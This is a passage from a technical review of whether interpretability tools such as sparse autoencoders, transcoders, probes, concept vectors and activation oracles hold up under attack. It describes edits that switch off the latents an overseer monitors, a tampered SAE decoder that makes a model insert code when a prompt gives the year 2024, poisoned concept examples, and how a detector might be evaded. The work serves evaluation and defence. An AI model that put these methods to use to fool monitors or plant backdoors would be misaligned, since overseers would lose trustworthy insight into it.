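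An evaluator could separate the explanations by repeating the attack with an SAE whose encoder or decoder keeps its random starting weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes such SAEs, and they do only modestly worse than fully trained ones when their reconstructions replace the hidden state. If one of them protected the model as well as a fully trained SAE, the learned concepts would have nothing to do with the protection. The evaluator should also report scores on ordinary tasks next to every attack rate.

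### Would a longer search succeed?

Every direct attack in the main experiment had the same limited number of search steps. To test whether that limit mattered, Saiyed and colleagues tripled it for 50 requests on two models. Strings made for the unmodified model got no better at passing the SAE. Their success rate fell from 10% to 4% on Gemma 2 9B and stayed at 34% on Llama 8B. The researchers take this as a sign that longer optimisation doesn't easily get past the bottleneck.

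The most important attacker to consider is one who optimises against the SAE version of the model, but the paper doesn't report whether a longer search made that attacker's strings more successful against that version. It reports only their success against the unmodified model, which rose from 32% to 38% for Gemma and from 24% to 64% for Llama. The jump for Llama suggests that the shorter search had stopped well before its limit. The evidence therefore supports the claim that these SAEs made this search less productive within this budget, but it doesn't prove robustness.

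Saiyed and colleagues also compared which latents different texts activate. Attack strings are about as similar to each other as random texts are, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.36 between two attack strings and 0.33 between two random texts, a figure given in the appendix. The paper concludes that the attacks converge on a shared set of latents, but it bases this on the lower similarity of 0.09 between an attack string and random text. That low similarity does show that attack strings activate unusual latents, which might help someone detect them.

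### How the output can hold while the readout changes

These results are compatible with the fragile readouts because an edit can replace most of the active latents while barely changing the reconstruction. Suppose an SAE has 50 active latents, 15 with a value of 3 and 35 with a value of 0.1, and that the decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles. If an edit replaces all 35 weak latents with others of the same value, the concept overlap ratio falls to 30%. The reconstruction, which has a length of about 11.6, moves by only 0.1 × √70, or about 0.84. That is 7% of its length, so the later layers receive nearly the same input as before.

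The attackers' aims differ too. An untargeted attack on the readout succeeds if it displaces the top latents in any direction, whereas an attack on the output has to push the reconstruction to a specific place that makes the model comply throughout its answer. A narrow bottleneck can obstruct the output attack while leaving dozens of latents close to their cutoffs, where they are easy to switch on or off.

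For an operator, protection and monitoring are separate benefits. Saiyed and colleagues didn't test whether the readout stayed accurate under attack. A string that fails to extract a harmful answer could still switch off the latents an overseer was watching.

### A tampered decoder

The opposite case, where the readout stays the same and the output changes, requires tampering with the SAE. Operators often download SAEs that someone else trained, and inserting one makes its decoder part of the running model. Ahlers and colleagues showed that someone who publishes an SAE can change what the model writes by altering only the SAE's decoder. For any given hidden state, z and the readout stay the same, but the decoder turns z into a different ĥ.

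One harmless demonstration made three models insert an unrequested line into their code that prints "Hello World". Across each model's layers, the median share of answers containing the line was 92.4% for Gemma 3 4B, 87.8% for Qwen3 1.7B and 88.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. In another version, the line was meant to appear when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. This worked on 98.6% of tasks at one early layer of Gemma, with no insertions for 2023. It was unreliable elsewhere, with median success between 9% and 14% across each model's layers. Where it works, a behaviour test that never mentions 2024 would not detect the change.

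Several standard quality measures hardly moved. Reconstruction error rose by at most 4.2% at the nine layers checked. Loss recovered didn't fall on Gemma and fell by about half a percentage point or less on Llama, but on Qwen it fell from 76.8% to 60.5% at one layer. Compared with the untampered SAE, the median change in the HumanEval pass rate was −1.4 points for Gemma, −0.4 for Qwen and +12.2 for Llama. Two disentanglement metrics also barely changed, but Chanin's audit recommends dropping both, so their stability is weak evidence. Averages like these can easily hide a change that mainly affects one kind of request.

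The guarantee about the readout holds only for the same hidden state. Once the model adds a line, that line becomes part of its input, so its later hidden states and latents can differ. An operator who reads the latents but leaves h in place is safe from this attack, because the decoder has no influence on the model. The labels could still be at risk if a model infers them from the decoder directions, as in SAEVerbalizer.

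Tests of the readout and tests of behaviour therefore check different parts of the system:

| Test | Parts that can affect the result | Problem it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare active latents before and after an edit | Earlier layers and the encoder | A tampered decoder |
| Check labels against texts | Earlier layers, the encoder and the labels | A tampered decoder |
| Insert the reconstruction and check the output | All layers, the encoder and the decoder | A wrong label, or a latent that is easy to switch off |

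Ahlers and colleagues recommend verifying where an SAE came from and comparing the combined system with the unmodified model and a trusted SAE, on prompts with varied context. They didn't test these defences. Their results come from one training run per layer and a single harmless payload, so they show that such tampering is possible, but not how often a careful check would catch it.

### What a latent detects and what removing it does

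Even with an honest decoder, knowing when a latent is active doesn't reveal what it does to the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured the difference by removing one active latent at a time from the reconstruction and recording the change in the model's logits, which are its scores for each possible next token:

Δ_j = logits(ĥ without latent j) − logits(ĥ)

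Removing latent j subtracts its value times its decoder direction, so ĥ always moves along the same line. But the later layers also depend on the surrounding text, so movement along that line may change the logits in different ways. Hoang and colleagues compared the direction of Δ_j across many texts. If that direction stayed roughly constant, the latent could be a reliable control for steering.

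A latent can be value-like or pointer-like. A value-like latent relates to fixed information, such as the country a city is in. A pointer-like latent supports an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. Removing a latent that helps with copying should lower the score for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so there is no reason to expect its effect to follow one direction.

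Consistent directions were rare for both kinds of latent. Of the 10,632 value-like latents with enough data to analyse across three SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, 25 had a single consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Of 239 pointer-like latents, counted once for each task and SAE, three had a consistent direction and three more had effects confined to a few directions.

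The pointer-like latents still affected the model's behaviour. Removing nine of them together cut accuracy on a lookup task from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing random sets of nine with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. This control matters because Hoang and colleagues selected latents that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, which would also include latents that are active on almost any text. All the experiments used one layer of one small model, and mostly artificial prompts.

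Steering alone can't establish whether a latent's label is correct. A latent could be active exactly when a text contains reasoning and still do nothing useful when amplified, so the poor results from steering the supposed reasoning latents don't refute their labels. A successful steering experiment wouldn't confirm a label either, because a latent that has the desired effect on the output might also be active on texts without the concept.

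### Using latents to detect perturbed images

Some uses of an SAE don't require correct labels or predictable effects. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses latents to detect images altered to make a vision-language model describe something else. Its detector, SAEgis, picks the 256 latents whose activity rises most on attacked images. For a new image, it counts how many of these are active on the average image token, and it flags the image if the count exceeds a threshold that only 2% of a set of clean images exceed. A readout that changes under attack is useful here because SAEgis uses that change to detect the attack.

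The main version combines SAEs at three layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On images like those used to choose the latents, its average F1 score was 97.3 out of 100, slightly below the 98.0 of a simpler detector that compares hidden states directly. It did better than the simpler detector when the type of image changed, for example from medical scans to ordinary photographs, scoring 94.4 against 82.2. When the attack method was unfamiliar, the combination caught 90% to 99% of attacks, while the SAE at the layer that passes image information to the language model caught only 28% to 58% on its own. Reconstruction error was not a useful signal because it was almost the same for clean and attacked images.

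The false-alarm rate was harder to control. In one test, the detector's latents and threshold were chosen using medical images, and the detector was then tested on ordinary ones. It caught all 100 attacked images, but its precision of 81.9% implies that it also flagged about 22 of the 100 clean ones, far more than the intended 2%. If only one image in a thousand were attacked, rather than half, this false-alarm rate would produce about 220 false alarms for each real attack.

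None of the attacks tried to avoid the detector. An attacker who knew which latents the detector counts could search for an image that misleads the model while keeping those latents inactive. This is a realistic concern because Li and colleagues managed to switch off single latents. However, their attacks didn't also have to mislead the model, and SAEgis counts 256 latents at each of three layers.

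## Do the same tests apply to probes, transcoders and tools that describe activations in words?

The criteria for SAEs also apply to other tools, but failure looks different when the output is a single score or a sentence instead of a list of latents. Researchers have tested transcoders, the closest relatives of SAEs, with synonyms and paraphrases and found their readouts about as unstable as those of SAEs. They have also attacked concept activation vectors by tampering with the examples that define a concept. For tools that describe activations in words, most of the evidence concerns the more basic question of whether the tool reads the activation at all.

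### Transcoders

Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. An SAE on the residual stream reconstructs its own input. A transcoder takes the MLP's input h and approximates the MLP's output:

MLP(h) ≈ W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec

A transcoder can stand in for the MLP, and *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) calls it a "functional substitute". Like a sparse autoencoder's, its readout is a set of active latents with labels. A meaning criterion tests whether those labels fit the text, and an activation criterion measures how many of the top latents change. The earlier formula for the smallest shift that swaps two latents also applies, because it depends only on the encoder and the sparsity rule.

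Li and colleagues expected transcoders to share the weakness they found in SAEs, since neither is trained to be robust, but they did not test this. Ladner and Althoff (2026) have since compared the 20 most active latents at a target word before and after rewording, in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They replaced one content word with a synonym, replaced all the content words before the target, or had a language model rephrase the sentence. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity across layers, where 1 means the two sets of latents are identical.

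| Model | Tool | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

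The transcoder is much more stable than the SAE on GPT-2, less stable on Gemma 2, and about as stable on the other two models. A Jaccard similarity of 0.57 between two sets of 20 means they share 14 or 15 latents, so one synonym displaced roughly 12% to 27% of a transcoder's top latents. That is slightly less than the roughly 30% Li and colleagues measured for SAEs. The drops of 73% and 95% that Ladner and Althoff emphasise both come from the worst layer of GPT-2's SAE. The corresponding drops for GPT-2's transcoder are 30% and 62%.

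Some of the displaced latents may have switched off correctly because the synonym changed the sentence's meaning. The synonyms come from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by sense. It lists eight senses of "culture", and a synonym for the wrong sense would change the meaning. The edits also change the model's own state. Ladner and Althoff report that the model's predicted next word changes on 21% of the one-synonym edits, and they accept that the model's lack of robustness could explain much of the instability.

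In their most striking example, Gemma 2 2B processes a request about how to "culture a sample", and four of the SAE's eight top latents have biological labels. After the attack, all four are gone. But the attack searched the region spanned by the hidden states of synonym-swapped sentences, and no known text produces the hidden state it found. The example shows that the biological latents are easy to suppress for someone who can set the hidden state directly, which a prompt writer cannot do.

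### Proving that some latents will stay

Ladner and Althoff also calculate what no attack could do within a stated region. They draw a box around the hidden state, in which each coordinate can move by at most ε. Over that box, the pre-activation of latent i stays within

w_i · h + b_i ± ε‖w_i‖_1

where w_i is the latent's encoder row and ‖w_i‖_1 is the sum of its absolute entries. A latent in the top K is certain to remain there if fewer than K other latents have an upper limit that reaches its lower limit. If S latents pass this check, the Jaccard similarity can't fall below S / (2K − S).

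For an SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2, only two or three of the top 20 latents pass, which guarantees a similarity of 0.05 to 0.08. This guarantee is pessimistic because the box contains many hidden states that no sentence produces. The true worst case lies between this guarantee and the overlaps that attacks have reached.

The same method bounds how much a transcoder's output can differ from the MLP's anywhere in the box. The gap was generally larger for transcoders than for SAEs, as expected, because a transcoder has to reproduce a computation. Ladner and Althoff then retrained the GPT-2 SAE to shrink the gap. This cut the proven bound by about 90%, but the SAE's top latents were hardly more stable. Better reconstruction under attack therefore doesn't ensure a stable readout. The retrained SAE also had only 13.9 active latents on average, so its "top 20" must often have included inactive ones.

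### When the transcoder's model changes its answer

Behaviour tests raise the separate doubt that an overseer may be reading transcoder latents the model doesn't need. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that switched off the most active transcoder latents while Gemma 2 2B translated words. For some prompts, removing essentially all of them left the answer unchanged. The paper attributes this partly to information in the error term, the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

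In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, by contrast, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that the model's behaviour changed along with the readout. They added one irrelevant word to the end of each of 900 questions. With a random word such as "banana", Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell from 24.4% to 15.7%. They then used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which map how latents influence each other and the answer. Latents sensitive to the added word became more active and influential, while those belonging to the core reasoning became less so.

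Nobody chose these words to disrupt the transcoder, and it made sense for the readout to change, since the model was getting more questions wrong. A perfectly stable readout would have hidden this. The effect on accuracy may be partly an artefact of requiring single-token answers. When the models could answer freely, the effect was smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

### Crosscoders

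A crosscoder uses one set of latents for several hidden states at once, taken from different layers or from two versions of a model. Each latent adds up evidence from all of them:

pre-activation = Σ w^(m) · h^(m) + b, summed over the layers or models m

A separate decoder for each model then reconstructs that model's hidden state. When the two models are a base model and its chat version, a latent that matters only for the chat model supposedly represents something that chat training added.

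To meet the meaning criterion, a latent must therefore be attributed to the right model as well as have a label that fits the text. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that this attribution can be wrong even without an adversary. The usual sparsity penalty makes crosscoders misclassify some latents as exclusive to the chat model, and BatchTopK largely removes the problem. Even with BatchTopK, the crosscoder's error terms contain a lot of information about how the chat model behaves.

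The prediction by Li and colleagues remains a conjecture for crosscoders, and the design of crosscoders doesn't show whether it is correct. An attacker has to change a sum over several hidden states, which could be harder than changing one, but a single token can disturb all of them at once.

### Linear probes

A probe outputs one score for one concept chosen in advance. The meaning criterion is that the score should be above the threshold exactly when the text contains the concept. The activation criterion is that the score moves by a stated amount or crosses the threshold. The population-level scenarios do not apply to probes, because there is no set of latents to compare.

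The formula for the shortest shift that flips a probe is the same as for a JumpReLU latent, so a probe has no built-in advantage over a single latent. Its advantage comes from using labelled examples to place the boundary, whereas an SAE is trained without labels. A probe does have a built-in advantage over a whole readout, because a readout has dozens of boundaries and an attacker who only wants to reduce the overlap can push on whichever are closest.

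Li and colleagues' probes lost little accuracy on the edited texts, but those edits targeted the SAE, not the probes. Monitors built on activations can lose accuracy when someone optimises against them.

### Concept activation vectors

Adversarial tests of concept-based tools began with images, several years before anyone attacked SAEs. A concept activation vector (CAV) comes from a linear classifier that separates the hidden states of example images, such as striped textures, from those of random images. The vector v points towards "more striped". A method called TCAV then measures how much a step in that direction would raise the model's confidence in a class:

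S(x) = (gradient of the class score at the hidden state of x) · v

If S is positive for most pictures of zebras, stripes appear to help the model recognise zebras. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, included a small test with other images that an attack had made the model classify as zebras. The TCAV scores for the attacked images had a different distribution from those for real zebras, and the paper suggests using such differences to detect attacks. The attack in this test was designed to fool the model rather than TCAV.

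Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked the tool. They left the model and the pictures under study untouched and altered only the example images that define the concept. For each example x, they searched for a change δ of at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel that minimises

‖f(x + δ) − μ‖

Here f gives the hidden state and μ is the average hidden state of another set of images. In the untargeted attack, those images are unrelated to the concept, so the examples stop representing it. In the targeted attack, those images come from a second concept. For instance, pushing pictures of corgis towards honeycomb textures made corgis appear important to the model's recognition of honeycombs.

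The untargeted attack greatly reduced the apparent importance of scales for several kinds of snake, although for green snakes at one layer the score fell only slightly. The same altered images also worked on models the attacker had not used, and they disrupted a second tool, which draws pictures of what a neuron responds to. On a measure of visual difference, two ordinary runs of that tool differed by 0.26, while attacked and ordinary runs differed by about 1.4.

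This result is cleaner than those of most attacks on text because the attack preserves the input's meaning. Pixel changes this small leave a corgi looking like a corgi, whereas replacing a word can change what a sentence is about. Brown and Kvinge also chose concepts and classes with an obvious expected answer, so a report that stripes don't matter for recognizing zebras is very probably wrong.

Unlike a malicious prompt, this attack requires access to the examples, which for a language model would be the texts used to train a probe or label latents. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) shows that several ways of computing CAVs are equivalent when there are as many positive as negative examples, though one of them also needs strong regularisation. Tampering that moves the vector under one of these methods should therefore move it under the others. The paper also presents another attack on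 TCAV.

### Tools that answer in words

A verbalizer is a language model that receives hidden states from another model and describes them in ordinary language. Patchscopes, an early method, needs no training. It inserts a hidden state into a model while the model processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses an oracle that is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study and receives one hidden state for each token of the text.

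Tools that describe activations in words have no latents to count, and their output is a claim that can be true or false. But a true claim doesn't show that the model under study represented the fact. If the text mentions Paris and the tool answers that the city is in France, the model may have represented that fact, or the tool may have detected "Paris" in the activations and supplied the rest from its own training.

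*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. It compared Patchscopes and a trained verbalizer called LIT with a baseline in which the same language model was given only the text and the question.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
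| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

LIT beat the baseline on some categories, including athletes' sports on Llama (0.84 against 0.76), but on average the activations gave no advantage. These scores show that this kind of benchmark can't distinguish between reading an answer from the activations and guessing it. They don't prove that LIT ignores the information in the activations.

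A second experiment supports the guessing explanation. Millicent Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the original text from Llama's hidden states, then gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary language model, which answered correctly 64% of the time on average, the same as LIT. The activations evidently preserve enough of the text for a verbalizer to do well without any further information about the model. In a third experiment, the verbalizer had knowledge that the model under study lacked, and tended to make up answers from its own knowledge.

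A better test uses information that isn't in the text. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) study when to trust an oracle's answer. They use models fine-tuned to hold a secret word that never appears in their outputs, and the oracle has to recover it. If an auditor can list the possible words, the most reliable method is to have the oracle score each one. If the oracle has to answer freely, agreement among 20 sampled answers gives the best-calibrated confidence. Their comparison doesn't cover attacks that make the oracle wrong in the same way every time, and agreement would be less useful against those.

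Attempts to improve these tools have run into the same confound. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report that current oracles invent details and give vague answers, and that they are hard to evaluate because they might be recovering the input text. Their changes to training improved capability only marginally, though they also released a set of evaluations. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one model to reconstruct a text from the activation, without showing it any question, and another to answer from that text alone. An evaluator can then inspect the reconstruction, but such a system seems better suited to showing what the activation kept of the input than to revealing something the input never mentioned.

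A text-only baseline is worth running even on small checks. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Qwen3-8B gave 14 details about the film *Her*, three of them wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as low confidence, and two of those were wrong. The text-only baseline, asking Qwen follow-up questions, worked about as well.

Oracles can also fail by omission. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the oracle can express it in its answer. If a probe finds the concept and the oracle doesn't mention it, an overseer shouldn't treat the omission as evidence that the concept is absent.

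None of these experiments included a search for edits that mislead a verbalizer. Such a search would need a text-only control at every step. A verbalizer that mostly reconstructs the text might give the same correct answer after every harmless edit, and so look robust while revealing nothing about the model. An evaluator should therefore use questions that can't be answered from the text, such as what the secret word is, and check that the secret still determines the answer after the edit.

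### Labels written from a latent's direction

SAEVerbalizer avoids one of these problems. It labels an SAE latent from its decoder direction and never receives hidden states from a particular text, so a prompt writer can't change its labels. Meng and colleagues injected the direction at different strengths and measured how often the labels agreed with filtered labels from Neuronpedia. On their main set of 1,000 latents, agreement stayed between 50.6% and 53.6% for strengths from 0.1 to 1, and fell to 18.9% at 0.01. Changing the prompt's wording or the place of injection made little difference.

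These experiments check design choices rather than attack the verbalizer. Meng and colleagues retrained the verbalizer for each alternative prompt or injection setting, so the results don't show how a trained verbalizer performs with one it wasn't trained on. Agreement with the reference labels also doesn't show that a label is correct, since the reference labels can have the same faults as other automatic labels. An adversarial test would alter the direction slightly and check whether the label changes more than the latent's activations do.

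### Known concepts as a yardstick

Most of the tests so far lack a reliable record of which concepts an edited text contains. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) use a task whose concepts are known. They build a supervised dictionary, in which each direction stands for one of those concepts, and compare SAEs with it.

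Their task for GPT-2 Small is to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". A simple way to get a direction for a concept in such a task is to subtract averages:

v_Anna = (average hidden state when the answer is Anna) − (average hidden state over all sentences)

A supervised dictionary shows roughly how well any dictionary could separate and control the concepts in that model, so an SAE with an imperfect score may still be close to the practical limit. The comparison doesn't require the SAE to find the same directions, as long as its latents are similarly useful. Makelov and colleagues found that newer designs, including TopK SAEs, were competitive with the supervised dictionary on separation and control.

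Their setup would suit an adversarial test, though they did not attack either dictionary. Changing "shop" to "park" leaves the answer as Anna, so a readout that loses Anna has changed when it should not have. Changing the second "Tom" to "Anna" makes the answer Tom, so a readout that still gives Anna has missed the difference. Both edits replace one word, and a program can determine the right answer without a human judge. Li and colleagues' searches cannot detect small but important changes like the second.

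The supervised dictionary would also help to show whether an edit changed the model's hidden state or only the SAE's readout of it. If an edit removes Anna from the SAE's readout but not from the supervised one, the hidden state still contains the name and the SAE has missed it. If the name disappears from both, the hidden state has probably changed. For a fair comparison, the evaluator would have to search for damaging edits against each dictionary separately. The results would apply to a handful of concepts in template sentences, which is a narrow basis for judging an SAE with thousands of latents.

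Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, build known concepts into the SAE. In their image models, one part of the SAE is trained to detect whether and where features such as a beard appear, and the rest is trained without preassigned concepts. They use the SAE to detect images altered to fool the classifier and to see which concepts such attacks distort. The reference answers come from other AI models, so they can be wrong too. The attacks are also designed to fool the classifier, not to find the inputs on which the SAE performs worst.

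### Which combinations remain untested

In the table, "untested" means that no published test with edited or attacked inputs is known for that combination.

| Tool | Meaning criterion | Activation criterion | Behaviour criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoder | Untested: nobody has checked the lost labels against the reworded texts | Synonyms and rephrasing displace many top latents (Ladner and Althoff) | One added word changes both answers and attribution graphs (Shimgekar and colleagues) |
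| Crosscoder | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Linear probe | At most 4.5 points more misses, on edits aimed at an SAE (Li and colleagues) | Size of the change in score not reported for those edits | Does not apply to a probe that only reads |
| Concept activation vector | Altered examples give wrong answers for obvious pairs such as stripes and zebras (Brown and Kvinge) | The same attack shifts TCAV scores | Untested |
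| Activation oracle or other verbalizer | Untested: existing controls check for guessing, without attacks | Untested | Untested |
| SAEVerbalizer | Untested: only agreement with reference labels | Stable across most injection strengths, without attacks (Meng and colleagues) | Untested |
| Supervised dictionary for a language model | Untested | Untested | Untested: compared with SAEs on control, without attacks (Makelov and colleagues) |
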